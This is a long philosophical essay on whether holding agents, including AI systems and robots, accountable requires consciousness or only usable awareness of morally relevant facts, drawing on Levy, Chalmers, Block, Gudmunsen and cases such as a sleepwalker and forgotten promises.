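In 2023, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, with 17 co-authors, proposed a way to assess AI systems for consciousness without first deciding which theory of consciousness is true. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) explains that the group looked for "fairly clear indicators" of consciousness in the leading theories and showed how to check a system for them. The group assumed computational functionalism and that theories based on brains can apply to machines. The Decoder's *Researchers identify potential indicators of consciousness in AI systems* lists the theories they used, including global workspace, higher-order and attention schema theories. Integrated information theory is not among them because it conflicts with computational functionalism.

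Global workspace theory, for example, yields four indicators: specialised modules that can work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity, a broadcast from the workspace to all modules, and a form of attention that lets the system consult the modules one after another to solve a complex problem. An assessor looks for these in how the system is built and processes information. Asking the system whether it is conscious is much less useful. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* points out that a chatbot's training on human writing pushes it to claim consciousness, while its makers push it to deny this, so neither answer is believable.

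The group published the latest version of its method in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in November 2025. Each indicator a system meets is a reason to be more confident that the system is conscious, but no set number of indicators counts as a pass. How much more confident one should be depends on how far one trusts the theory behind the indicator.

Anyone who rejects functionalism will not become much more confident that an AI is conscious because it performs the right computations. Block has suggested a "meat condition", a biological requirement for experience that no computation can meet. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (2026), Seth, Block and Tononi argue from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming disputes their case. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), he finds both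 "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious.

This dispute is about experience, but the indicators may be useful for accountability whichever side is right. If a robot has a workspace that broadcasts "there is a child behind the door" to its planning, memory and control of movement, the information can affect what it does whether or not it feels anything. Finding such a workspace is weak evidence that the robot has feelings, but much better evidence that it has access to the information.

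### What follows from not knowing

People draw at least three conclusions from our ignorance about awareness, and each needs its own argument. The first, that we cannot build what we do not understand, is false as a general rule. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and evolution produced human awareness without any understanding. Ignorance does make success hard to plan, which is all that Bello and Bridewell claimed.

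A more serious worry is that we could not verify success. The bakers could see the bread rise, but experience in a machine has no agreed outward sign. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that within five to thirty years AI systems may or may not be richly conscious, and experts will not know which. The worry is weaker for access, because an engineer can change what a system has registered, for instance by removing the child from behind the door, and see whether its choice changes.

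Finally, some philosophers conclude that accountability should not depend on something we cannot detect. This is a claim about what accountability requires, and it doesn't follow from the difficulty of verification without a further argument. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, supplies one. He calls it the Epistemic Challenge and finds earlier versions in Floridi and Sanders and in the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who observed that people blame one another on the basis of how others appear to them. In outline, it runs:

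1. Humans do not know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If they do not know this, their judgments about who is a moral agent cannot be sensitive to consciousness.
3. If those judgments are not sensitive to consciousness, then consciousness is not a condition of moral agency.

The conclusion is that moral agency does not require consciousness.

An obvious objection is that we do know other people are conscious, because each of us is conscious and other humans have the same kind of body, brain and evolutionary history. It would be bizarre if only one of us felt anything. Gudmunsen accepts this and limits his claim to non-humans. He argues that we have no comparable way of knowing whether a machine or an insect is conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition that applies to them. He considers a counterexample from *Star Trek*, whose viewers never doubt that the alien Worf is conscious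 and open to blame. He answers that Worf is visibly a man with facial prosthetics, and that viewers are much less sure about a sentient gas.

He also appeals, more tentatively, to an argument by the philosophers David Papineau and Peter Carruthers. In humans, certain functions always occur together with certain kinds of neurons. Our concept of consciousness might refer to the functions or to the neurons, and nothing in how we use the concept decides which. If so, there is no definite fact about whether a creature with the same functions but different hardware is conscious.

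### Real but hard to check

The other objection is that a condition can be real even if nobody can check it. Himma argues that if moral agency requires consciousness, our inability to detect it means only that we can't tell which beings are moral agents. The philosopher Leonard Dung, writing about which beings have moral status, gives the example of water, which would still be H2O if nobody could test for it.

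Gudmunsen answers with a thought experiment about a planet, EarthX, where half of the water-like liquid is H2O and half is a different compound, XYZ, and nobody can ever tell them apart. He argues that it would be odd to say that half of the inhabitants' statements about water are false, because their word covers both liquids. In the same way, he argues, "moral agent" cannot refer to a hidden difference in consciousness.

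The example is clever, but its conclusion depends on the inhabitants having learned their word from samples of both liquids. If every sample had been H2O until a traveller came across a lake of XYZ, many philosophers would say that he was wrong to call it water, even if he had no means of finding out. Our situation with machines is more like the traveller's. People learned whom to hold responsible from other people, who were all conscious, so holding a machine without experience responsible may be a similar mistake.

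In his second defence, Gudmunsen argues that humans and non-humans are equal candidates for moral agency before we have a theory of it, so adopting a condition that we can check only in humans is unjustifiably human-centred. He compares someone who does this to a physicist who keeps Newtonian mechanics because it is better known, though it can't explain quantum events. But Newtonian mechanics gives wrong answers about quantum events, whereas a consciousness condition may only leave us without an answer about machines, which is inconvenient but may be correct.

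The jury could not be certain that Parks was asleep, but the rules on burden of proof let it reach a verdict. A society that thought accountability required experience could set a similar rule for machines. If it required proof of experience before blaming a machine, it would blame none for now and would instead hold the people who built and used them accountable.

Gudmunsen also warns that people have done harm by excluding others, and he favours erring towards inclusion when in doubt. This is a strong argument about moral status, because a being that we wrongly ignore may suffer. It is much weaker for accountability, because a machine that we wrongly excuse probably loses little, and blaming a machine that cannot bear blame may let its makers avoid the blame they deserve.

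The Epistemic Challenge is therefore a good reason to look for conditions that people can check, but it does not prove that experience is unnecessary. To prove that, one would have to show that a being without feeling can do everything accountability requires.

### Measuring awareness and leaving experience aside

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) proposes assessing machines for awareness instead of consciousness, on the grounds that awareness is easier to assess. It defines awareness as a system's abilities to process, store, retrieve and use information for goal-directed action, and leaves open whether such a system feels anything. Pilots and aviation researchers already use "situation awareness" in much this way, to mean noticing what matters around the aircraft, understanding it and anticipating what will change.

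Meertens and colleagues set four requirements for any test of awareness so defined:

- It must suit the domain a system works in, since a delivery robot and a language model need different information.
- It must measure several dimensions separately, because a system can be good at one and poor at another.
- It must work at different scales, from one drone to a whole swarm.
- It must predict how well the system will do on particular tasks, and also reveal more general abilities, so that one can compare different systems.

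The result is a profile of a system's awareness rather than a verdict on whether it is aware. This seems a sensible way to find out what a machine can take into account without waiting for a theory of consciousness. But the approach is meant to help people design, compare and oversee machines, and accountability requires at least two more things.

Block's access consciousness belongs to a subject, but Meertens and colleagues deliberately leave the subject out of their notion of awareness, which lets them apply it to a swarm. Even if a swarm of firefighting drones registered everything relevant about a fire, it would still be unclear what should be held accountable for a house the swarm had let burn.

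The other concerns what a person is aware of. Parks must have used information about the roads to reach the house, so by this definition he was aware of a good deal. A single overall score would hide what was wrong with him, but a profile of separate scores could show that he was good at finding his way and very poor at recognising the people in front of him or what he owed them.

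## Awareness as information an agent can use

If an agent is aware of any information it uses, then Parks was aware of the roads, and a lack of awareness can't explain why he was not accountable. Bello and Bridewell mean something narrower, a "thin, computational notion of awareness" that corresponds to levels of information availability. But they do not list the levels, explain what the information must be available to, or identify the level an accountable agent has to reach. They also admit that they have not explained how an action the agent is considering becomes consciously available.

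Bello and Bridewell's example of a system without such awareness is Soar, a program researchers have long used to build AI agents. In each cycle, a Soar agent takes in what it perceives, adds stored knowledge and selects one operation to carry out. If its rules don't settle which one, it simulates the results of its options. Bello and Bridewell claim that Soar agents are not aware of any information, because nothing in this process distinguishes rote actions from actions the agent can reflect on. This claim is puzzling, because a Soar agent keeps its current information in a working memory that all its rules can read. That information seems highly available, even if the principles the agent uses to choose are not.

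The puzzle arises because "levels of information availability" could mean that an agent has awareness only if some of its information is more available than the rest, or that an agent is aware of any information that is available enough, even if all its information is. Bello and Bridewell seem to intend the first meaning, since their account of control requires an agent to separate potentially conscious content from unconscious content. But it is hard to see why accountability should depend on this contrast. The delivery robot that checks every movement against everything it knows has all its information equally available, and that is no reason to excuse it. The important question is how available the information has to be, which philosophers have discussed in more detail.

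### Direct availability for control

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests reserving "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for the mental functions that accompany it. He defines awareness, roughly, as "direct availability for global control". An agent is aware of a piece of information if its central systems can access it directly and use it to control many kinds of behaviour. An agent with language can usually report the information too.

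This notion of awareness is purely functional, so finding the mechanism that makes information available in this way would explain it. Chalmers counts explaining awareness among the "easy" problems of consciousness, though he expects the details to take a century or two. The hard problem is explaining why experience accompanies any of these functions.

Chalmers expects awareness and experience to occur together in ordinary life. Every difference a person experiences between colours corresponds to a difference that her visual system has registered and that she can report. He also argues that a silicon copy of a brain with the same fine-grained organisation would have the same experiences. So one can accept his definition of awareness without assuming that an aware machine would feel nothing. But his argument covers only machines organised like a brain, and information could be directly available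 for control in a machine organised quite differently.

In *Availability*, a reply to Block, Chalmers (1997) refined the definition so that information counts as available if the agent could use it, whether or not she does. Block had used the person who fails to notice a pneumatic drill as an example of experience without access. Chalmers answers that information about the noise was available to her all along, but she did not use it. He says something similar about an experiment by George Sperling, in which people see nine letters but can report only three at a time. All nine were plausibly available until reporting some of them made the others unavailable. The word "directly" excludes information that takes some work to retrieve, such as a childhood neighbour's name that comes back after ten minutes.

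This is close to what accountability needs, but Chalmers was looking for a function that always accompanies experience. He suggests that if some patients have experiences under anaesthesia, the information may reach a place from which it could have directed their behaviour if the mechanisms of control had not been mostly shut down. Such a patient would count as aware, but nobody would blame her for failing to warn the surgeon about a mistake. To be accountable, an agent also needs control mechanisms that are working at the time.

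### Levy's consciousness thesis

Neil Levy's 2014 book on consciousness and moral responsibility asks directly what a responsible person has to be conscious of. According to his consciousness thesis, a person is morally responsible for an act only if she is conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. Caruso explains several limits that Levy puts on this claim:

- Consciousness of these facts is necessary for responsibility, but Levy does not say it is sufficient. He in fact believes that luck prevents anyone from ever being responsible for anything, and hopes that the more modest thesis will at least reduce unjust blame.
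- The relevant facts are those that make the act good or bad, and the person must be conscious of them under a suitable description. A nurse may know that she is giving an injection without knowing that she is giving the wrong drug.
- She need not be conscious of every mental state that influenced her. If she had to be, nobody would ever be responsible.
- What counts is the facts as she takes them to be. In Levy's example, a man steals a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. He may be blameworthy even if the widow is rich and had thrown the bag away.

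Levy uses "consciousness" to mean what he calls personal availability. Information is personally available to an agent if she can retrieve it easily and effortlessly for use in reasoning, and if it is "online", meaning that it is already guiding her behaviour. Retrieval is easy if many kinds of ordinary cue would bring the information to mind. If she needs a leading question, the information was not personally available. Block's access consciousness is very similar, but Block, unlike Levy, makes the information's wide reach part of the definition.

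The thesis does not require anyone to start an action consciously. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, brain activity that precedes voluntary movement began about 350 milliseconds before people reported an urge to move. Some writers concluded that conscious intentions do nothing. Levy thinks this is irrelevant to responsibility, which depends on whether a person's conscious consideration of reasons affects what she does. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, point out that even a sudden act, such as pushing a child out of the way of a car, typically takes much longer than 350 milliseconds. Engineers therefore have to ask whether the relevant facts can affect what the program does before the act is over, but they can ignore which moment in its operation might correspond to a conscious decision to act.

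### From availability to responsibility

Levy's argument for the thesis relies on global workspace theory, which *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022), by Matt King and Peter Carruthers, also adopts. It can be set out in five steps:

1. When a person is conscious of a fact, her brain broadcasts the information to many different mental systems.
2. The broadcast brings the fact together with her beliefs, values, commitments and plans. Information that her brain does not broadcast stays within the few processes that use it.
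3. Consciousness therefore lets her respond flexibly to a fact. Without it, she responds only to the cues that practice has built into her routines.
4. She controls the moral significance of her act only if she can treat the facts behind it as reasons, and the act expresses her values only if she can assess those facts against them. Both require the integration that consciousness provides.
5. On the two leading accounts of responsibility, a person is responsible either for what she controls or for what expresses her values. On both accounts, then, she must be conscious of the facts that make her act good or bad.

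Parks is the extreme case, but Levy also applies the argument to people who are awake. In an experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants rated a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. Participants rated the man as better qualified whichever description he was given, and they gave more weight to the quality he had. They apparently wanted a man and adjusted the criteria to fit, without realising it.

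Suppose one of these participants sincerely rejects sexism and would have changed his mind if he had noticed what he was doing. Levy accepts that the decision was sexist. But the participant was conscious only of a plausible criterion, such as the value of education, so he could compare only that with his values. Levy concludes that the participant did not control the sexism of his decision, that the sexism did not express his values, and that he is not directly responsible for it.

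Many people will find this too lenient. A 2015 review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine objects that the mere potential for broadcast may be enough for responsibility, since the man would have examined his attitudes and corrected them if he cared more about equality. His failure to do so may therefore express his values. This objection works well against anyone who thinks that responsible people must have the relevant fact in mind, but less well against Levy, whose definition already includes information that ordinary cues would bring up. These participants' bias showed up only in a controlled experiment, and even a man who cared a great deal about equality might not have found it by introspection.

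Other critics think Levy excuses too few people. Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility*, accepts Levy's thesis for the sake of argument, but argues that it excuses far more people than Levy allows because unconscious influences are so common. Levy replies by citing an experiment on students at a Princeton seminary. The students had to walk across campus to give a talk, and on the way they passed a man working for the researchers, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and moaning. Of the students told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with plenty of time.

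The hurried students probably did not realise how strongly the time pressure affected them. According to Levy, they still knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help, and they could assess that fact against their values, although the hurry biased the assessment. This is a good reply if the students had noticed that the man might be ill, but some may have been too rushed to notice. It also helps show that an accountable program would not have to know everything that influenced its choice, which no human knows either.

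The argument's scientific steps are also disputed. Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, reports that Chandra Sripada denies that flexible control needs such wide integration of information, and that Liad Mudrik and colleagues deny that such integration requires consciousness. If Mudrik and colleagues are right, Levy's case for consciousness is weaker, but a machine might integrate information without being conscious and so have the kind of control he describes. Sripada's objection is more troublesome because, if correct, an agent could have enough control without integrating all the relevant facts with its values.

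The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland cite feats such as driving while asleep as evidence that people can have control without consciousness. Shepherd and Levy reply that sleepwalkers probably needed consciousness to learn the scripts they follow. Brain scans show that large areas of the cortex are active when people learn a new skill, and much smaller areas once they have mastered it.

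### Information that changes nothing

Hatcher's own objection is to Levy's requirement that the information be online. He returns to the man who steals a bag from a woman he believes is poor. Hatcher supposes that this belief does not motivate the theft and, if anything, makes it harder for the man. The man steals because he unconsciously wants to impress his dead father, who admired boldness. He still seems blameworthy, even though the fact that makes his act wrong is not guiding what he does.

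Levy can partly answer this, because in one passage that Caruso quotes, he requires only that the information shape "behavior or cognition", and a belief that makes a thief hesitate has affected his thinking. But if the thief instead knows the woman is poor and is completely indifferent, the knowledge has no effect on anything he thinks or does, and most people would blame him more for that. Hatcher is right that the information only has to be ready to influence the agent. In Hatcher's version of the thesis, a person can be blameworthy only for a response to a reason he is conscious of, and acting in spite of a reason counts as a response to it.

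Levy added the requirement, however, because people sometimes discover what they think about a subject only when they ask themselves, and he did not want to say that they had been conscious of it all along. A navigation program can raise the same problem. It may have a map from which it could work out that a route passes a school at the end of the school day, yet never do so unless somebody asks. It would be wrong to call the program aware of the children on the route. The solution is to require that the agent has already registered the fact, but not that the fact is already guiding it.

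An indifferent thief also differs from a machine that has no way to take a fact into account. Suppose a robot's planner can read the message "person in the way", but none of its rules for choosing a movement mentions people. The message then cannot change what the robot does. The thief didn't treat the woman's poverty as a reason to leave the bag alone, but he could have.

With these corrections, one can say more exactly what Bello and Bridewell's informational component is. An agent has it, with respect to a fact about what it is doing, when all of the following are true:

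1. The agent has registered the fact, or what it takes to be the fact.
2. Ordinary cues would be enough to bring the fact into its reasoning about what to do.
3. In that reasoning, the fact can combine with the agent's other information, its aims and its norms.
4. The result can change what the agent does while there is still time.

Under this definition, an agent can be aware of a fact without thinking about it or feeling anything, and even if the fact doesn't change the outcome.

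### Ordinary judgments about feeling

Levy holds that responsibility does not require experience. He even accepts that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions like a person but has no experience, would have all the awareness a person has. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues against him on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd has tested what people without philosophical training think.

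*Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (Shepherd, 2014) describes three online experiments. In the first, 166 people read about Jim, who cannot consciously see anything on his right side but guesses correctly what is there. After winning $100 from Jim at darts, Larry creeps up and silently sneers at him, and Jim punches him in the nose. Larry is on Jim's blind side in some versions and on the side he can see in others. In the second, 144 people read that Jim cannot consciously control his left hand, and that he punches Larry with either that hand or his right. In the third, 179 people read about Sal, a humanoid machine that behaves exactly like a human being and either steals or returns a wallet. Some read that Sal is conscious and others that he is not.

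Participants rated how far they agreed that the character had acted of his own free will, from 1 to 6. For Jim, the table gives two averages, because he was violent in some versions and peaceful in others:

| Who acts | With consciousness or conscious control | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Jim, blind on one side | 5.64 and 5.06 | 4.17 and 4.21 |
| Jim, with a hand he can't control | 5.80 and 5.37 | 2.91 and 2.14 |
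| Sal, the humanoid machine | 4.98 | 2.97 |

Blindness had a weaker effect than one might expect. Even when Jim could not consciously see Larry, participants on average leaned towards saying that Jim acted freely. Part of the reason is that 40 of the 99 people who read this version thought Jim was aware of punching Larry anyway. Among the other 59, the average rating was 3.85, still slightly above the middle of the scale. The much larger drop in the second experiment may have more to do with control than with information, because in that experiment Jim can see Larry but can't control his own hand.

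Sal is the most relevant character here because his conscious and unconscious versions behave identically. Shepherd concludes that perhaps no purely functional account can capture what people think about consciousness and responsibility. If so, the informational component leaves out something most people consider important.

But the description of the unconscious Sal rules out conscious deliberation as well as feeling. Participants' answers about whether Sal decided to take or return the wallet, and whether he was in control, closely followed their answers about free will. It is odd to deny that a machine decided something when it behaves exactly as a person who decided would, so many participants may have imagined a machine that does not weigh anything. In that case, they were reacting to a lack of usable information as well as a lack of feeling. Shepherd himself suggests that people may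 find it hard to imagine unconscious deliberation. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to describe a machine that weighs reasons, including moral ones, but feels nothing.

Shepherd and Levy give three reasons to look beyond access consciousness. There are theories of consciousness besides the one Levy uses, most theories try to explain experience as well as access, and Levy's thesis states only a necessary condition. The first two are good reasons for more research, but they are not evidence that responsibility requires feeling. The third limits how far Levy's thesis can support Bello and Bridewell. Levy argues that people without access are not responsible, but it does not follow that a machine with access is responsible.

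### Which kind of availability accountability needs

A fact that an agent has information about can be in several different positions:

- **Stored.** The agent has the information somewhere in memory, but it may be doing nothing. Silby, in *On A Distinction Between Access and Phenomenal Consciousness*, reports Block's view that facts of this kind, such as the Earth's distance from the Sun, are not access-conscious merely because one could reactivate them.
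- **Steering.** The information affects what the agent does by a fixed route, and the agent can't use it for anything else.
- **Available on demand.** The agent is not thinking about the information, but an ordinary cue would bring it into reasoning.
- **Under consideration.** The agent is reasoning with the information now.

These positions can overlap, since information may be stored and guide behaviour at the same time. One fact may also be available to an agent while another, equally important, is not.

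A thermostat registers that a room is cold and switches on the heating, but it cannot use that information for anything else. Hatcher discusses an automatic door, which one could describe as responding to a pedestrian when it opens for her, but not to a car that crashes through it. He is willing to call this a minimal kind of control. If it is, accountability must require more than responding to information, since even a door can do that.

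People with blindsight are a more interesting case because they can reason well about other things. Block offers a possible explanation of their correct guesses, based on a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter. On this account, a specialised process in the patient's brain registers that a line is vertical. Damage has cut that process off from the systems that reason and plan, but it is still directly connected to the systems that produce responses. The patient can therefore say "vertical" without having a reason to. Afterwards he can reason from his answer, but only because someone prompted him to guess.

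Block also repeats a claim by the psychologist Anthony Marcel about patients who are thirsty. If the only glass of water stood where such a patient reports seeing nothing, he would make no attempt to pick it up. Block warns that the example takes some poetic licence, because these patients do not seem to see shapes well enough to recognise a glass. Their information is poor as well as hard to access, so blindsight does not fully isolate what availability contributes.

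A woman driving home while planning dinner slows when the car in front slows, although she is not thinking about it. If her passenger asked why she had braked, or a child ran into the road, she could immediately take the traffic into account, so information about the traffic is available to her on demand. She may remember nothing of the journey when she gets home, but that shows only that she did not store the information for long.

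On a quiet road, her driving might look the same as that of some of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's patients. He described patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during an epileptic seizure, mechanically and reportedly without any consciousness. An observer would notice the difference only when something happened that the routine did not cover. The same is true of machines, so an examiner who wants to know what information a robot can use has to test it in situations its designers did not prepare it for.

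The sleepwalker needs two rows in the table, because Parks had different kinds of access to different information:

| Agent and information | Stored | Steering | Available on demand | Under consideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: the room is cold | Briefly, if at all | Yes | No | No |
| Person with blindsight: the line is vertical | Briefly | Yes, when made to guess | No | No |
| Absent-minded driver: the car in front is slowing | Briefly | Yes | Yes | No |
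| Sleepwalker: the layout of the streets | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Sleepwalker: he must not hurt his wife's parents | Yes | No | Apparently not | Apparently not |

Accountability plausibly requires that the morally important facts be available to the agent on demand. Storing them is not enough, because Parks had not forgotten that it is wrong to stab people, but he could not use that knowledge that night. Nor is it enough for the facts to guide behavior, or the blindsight patient would be answerable for a guess he had no reason to make. The agent need not be thinking about the facts, however. A shop assistant who has short-changed tourists for years may no longer give it any thought, but she is still accountable because she knows what she is doing and could stop.

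The absent-minded driver is accountable on the same grounds if she runs a red light that she registered and could have taken into account. If she never registered the light, the fact that it was red was in none of the four positions, and any blame must rest on something else, such as an earlier decision to look at her phone.

It therefore matters which parts of a machine can use a record. A self-driving car might record a cyclist in a log that its engineers can read but its planner cannot. The log would help investigators establish what happened in a crash, but the car could not use it to avoid the cyclist.

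## Accountability for acts done without awareness

Al phones Randy at home to say that they are out of bourbon, and Randy promises to buy some. But Randy is thinking about a paper on omissions when he passes the liquor store, and he reaches the office without the bourbon. Al, who has wanted an Old Fashioned all day, blames him.

Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, think that Randy is accountable in the full sense, in which resentment can be appropriate. It is hard to say what he did to deserve resentment, since he neither decided to break his promise nor noticed that he was breaking it. *Mnemonic agency?* observes that people routinely blame one another for forgetting, as if they could control what they remember, though most would struggle to say what this control is.

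Randy's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that accountability requires usable information. Philosophers in this debate usually treat awareness as true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. In that sense Randy was aware of his promise all along, since he never stopped believing that he had made it. But information is usable only if ordinary cues can bring it into a person's reasoning, and passing a liquor store, a very ordinary cue, didn't remind Randy to buy bourbon.

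### How Randy's attention missed the shop

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses research on attention to reconstruct what happened. A person can attend to very little at once, so something has to settle what gets attention. According to a leading model, the brain does this with a priority map:

1. Each thing the person could attend to gets a single score, which represents the expected value of attending to it. The processes that work out the scores combine many cues, and the person has no part in them.
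2. A rapid decision directs attention to whatever has the highest score. The encyclopedia counts this decision as something the person does.
3. The scores change as the person's situation changes.

Suppose that when Randy left home, the paper scored 7 and the bourbon 2. Those scores were sensible, because he couldn't buy bourbon there. Near the shop, the bourbon's score should have risen to 9 for a minute or two, but it stayed at 2, so Randy kept thinking about omissions. This is only a plausible explanation, since most of the research concerns what people look at, but psychologists widely think that attention to thoughts and memories works similarly.

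If the story is right, Randy's lapse came from a mechanism that responds to reasons. The scores usually follow a person's aims, and the errand would probably have scored much higher if Al had asked for heart medicine. Many philosophers think that control consists in this kind of responsiveness, so Randy may have had control without awareness.

Murray and Vargas take roughly this view. They call the relevant capacity vigilance, the capacity to become aware of considerations that matter to what one is doing. Part of the brain's control system monitors for conflicts between a person's current activity and his plans, and links each plan to cues. When this works, seeing the shop activates the plan to buy bourbon, which overrides the habit of carrying on to the office. Randy had this capacity but didn't use it as well as his promise required.

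They compare Randy with Faye, who is broke and out of work. She walks past a store where she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. Like Randy, she unknowingly passes up something she has good reason to do, but nobody would criticise her, because nothing she could see or remember would have told her about the prize. Randy had the information and only had to remember it, if necessary by writing himself a note.

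But Al's demand also has to be reasonable. Murray and Vargas describe two situations in which such a demand would be unreasonable. A traveller who is terrible at navigating can refuse to lead the group, and her companions can't blame her for not leading. A good navigator has an excuse if she believes she is in Brussels when she is in Amsterdam, because her circumstances keep her from navigating well. Neither excuse applies to Randy, who took on an easy errand and was in a normal state to carry it out.

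The same priority map can also support an excuse. The processes that produce the scores are imperfect, and near the shop they may have got the bourbon's value wrong by Randy's own standards. In that case, the encyclopedia suggests, he may have acted in ignorance, which excuses him unless the ignorance was his own fault. Other philosophers deny that he had any control, because he could not have decided to remember the bourbon as he passed the shop without already remembering it. According to Murray (2017), in *Responsibility and vigilance*, some philosophers respond to such cases by giving up the idea that responsibility requires control, while others deny that people like Randy are responsible.

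The excuse from ignorance would excuse too many people. A babysitter who gets absorbed in a game on her phone while a toddler climbs out of a window has also misjudged what deserved her attention, by her own standards as well as everyone else's, and few people would excuse her. The point about control is harder to answer, but it assumes that people control only what they decide to do. A typist who hits the wrong key didn't decide to hit it, yet she was in control of her typing in a way that someone having a seizure at the keyboard is not. Randy had this ordinary, fallible kind of control over his attention, and that seems enough for him to owe Al an apology.

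### Dropping the awareness condition

Some philosophers go further and conclude that responsibility doesn't require awareness. George Sher argued for this in his 2009 book against the "searchlight view", which holds that it does. In his best-known example, a woman leaves her dog in the car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there takes hours to sort out, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Sher holds that she can be responsible if her failure to notice the danger falls below a standard that applies to her and results from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is.

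Angela Smith reaches a similar conclusion from cases like forgetting a friend's birthday. What people notice and remember often depends on what they think is important. On her view, people are responsible for an attitude if it reflects their judgments about what matters, whether or not they chose it or knew they had it.

This works well for someone who never notices that his wife is exhausted, but less well for Randy, who may value Al's friendship as much as anyone could and still have been lost in thought. Murray and Vargas report that some philosophers refuse to blame people for such lapses because the lapses show no lack of care.

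Nomy Arpaly's main example concerns praise. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn meets men hunting for Jim, an escaped slave. Huck shares the moral beliefs of his time and thinks he ought to hand Jim over, but he can't bring himself to do it. Many readers admire him for this. Arpaly reads Huck as acting for good reasons without recognising that they are good. He may be moved by sympathy, or by a sense that Jim is a human being like himself.

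In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers say that Levy has to deny Huck any credit, because Levy holds that responsible people must be conscious of the facts that make their acts good or bad. This doesn't seem to follow. Huck knows that he is protecting Jim and what will happen to Jim if he doesn't. These facts are available to him and influence what he does, even though he draws the wrong moral conclusion from them. The case is good evidence that a praiseworthy agent need not believe it is acting rightly, but not that it can lack information about its act.

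### Attitudes nobody is conscious of

In 2012, Matt King and Peter Carruthers argued that people are never conscious of their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or intending to go home. Many philosophers assume that people are responsible only, or especially, for acts caused by attitudes they are conscious of. On King and Carruthers's view, if responsibility required such consciousness, nobody would ever be responsible for anything, so they urged philosophers to design theories of responsibility that don't depend on it.

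Carruthers has argued that only sensory material, including images and inner speech, becomes conscious, and that people infer their own attitudes from it. On this view, a woman who hears herself think "I must ring Mum" infers that she intends to ring her mother, much as she would infer a friend's intention if the friend said the words aloud.

Levy (2012), in *A role for consciousness after all*, replied that the evidence doesn't help either side. Even if people have no direct access to their attitudes, they reliably find out what they believe and want. They learn of some attitudes and not others, and learning of an attitude changes how they behave. Levy thinks responsibility depends on these differences, not on how people learn of their attitudes. He seems right. A woman who infers from her own sharp remarks that she is jealous of her sister can take the jealousy into account, and it makes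 no difference to her sister that she didn't discover it by introspection.

King and Carruthers's later argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on such a sweeping claim. They discuss Levy's example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks a necklace because her husband gave it to her on their first anniversary, but she doesn't realise that this is why. Levy says she isn't responsible for forgetting, because her knowledge of the anniversary influenced only her choice of necklace.

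King and Carruthers point out that the brain keeps evaluating things outside awareness to see whether they deserve attention. This is why a guest deep in conversation at a noisy party will suddenly hear someone across the room say her name. When a wife forgets her twelfth wedding anniversary, her knowledge of the date may have become active in the same way, competed for attention with her plans for the evening, and lost. Her forgetting would then reflect her own unconscious evaluation. How much to blame her depends on what took her attention instead. A crisis at work is a fairly good excuse, unlike a fantasy football league.

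King and Carruthers apply this to parents who forget a child in a hot car. Suppose a father's keys remind him of the car as he unlocks his office, and the knowledge that his child is still in it becomes active but fails to displace his thoughts of the meeting he is late for. King and Carruthers accept the unsettling implication that he may have lacked proper concern for the child at that moment, although they admit that usually nobody can tell whether the knowledge became active.

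This is hard to believe of a parent who is then devastated by what he has done. A thought's failure to win attention once is weak evidence about what a person values, because the system that ranks thoughts sometimes makes mistakes. King and Carruthers concede that a single result doesn't show that the wife cares too little about her marriage. But their argument does show that an act can draw on a person's values and reasons without her being aware of it. They think a sleepwalker is different because sleep has shut down the systems that evaluate and decide.

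### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

People who want to keep the awareness condition can often explain blame for an unaware act by tracing it to an earlier, aware one. A driver who is too drunk to notice a pedestrian is to blame for running her over because he chose to get drunk. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, say that this explanation works only if the person had enough control over the earlier act and could reasonably have been expected to know its likely consequences. Drunk driving is an easy case because everyone knows, or should know, what alcohol does to drivers.

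Other cases are harder. Randy could have set a reminder when Al phoned, so one might blame him for not doing so. But the idea probably never occurred to him, in which case he was as unaware of the earlier failure as of the later one. King and Carruthers raise this difficulty and add that the earlier fault is often much smaller than the later one. For example, taking a dog along on errands on a hot day is a little careless, but leaving it to suffocate is far worse.

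People may also be unable to foresee the results of their earlier choices. Vargas describes a manager who is brutally rude when he lays people off and no longer notices it. He became this way because, at fifteen, he set out to copy the boys who were popular with girls. He seems blameworthy for how he treats his staff, but no fifteen-year-old could be expected to foresee those layoffs.

In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defend a version of tracing. They trace blame to an earlier opportunity to avoid the lapse, whether or not the person made a conscious decision at that point. This covers Randy, who could easily have written himself a note. But it gives up the idea that all blame begins with a conscious choice, and it is close to Murray and Vargas's view that Randy had a capacity and failed to use it.

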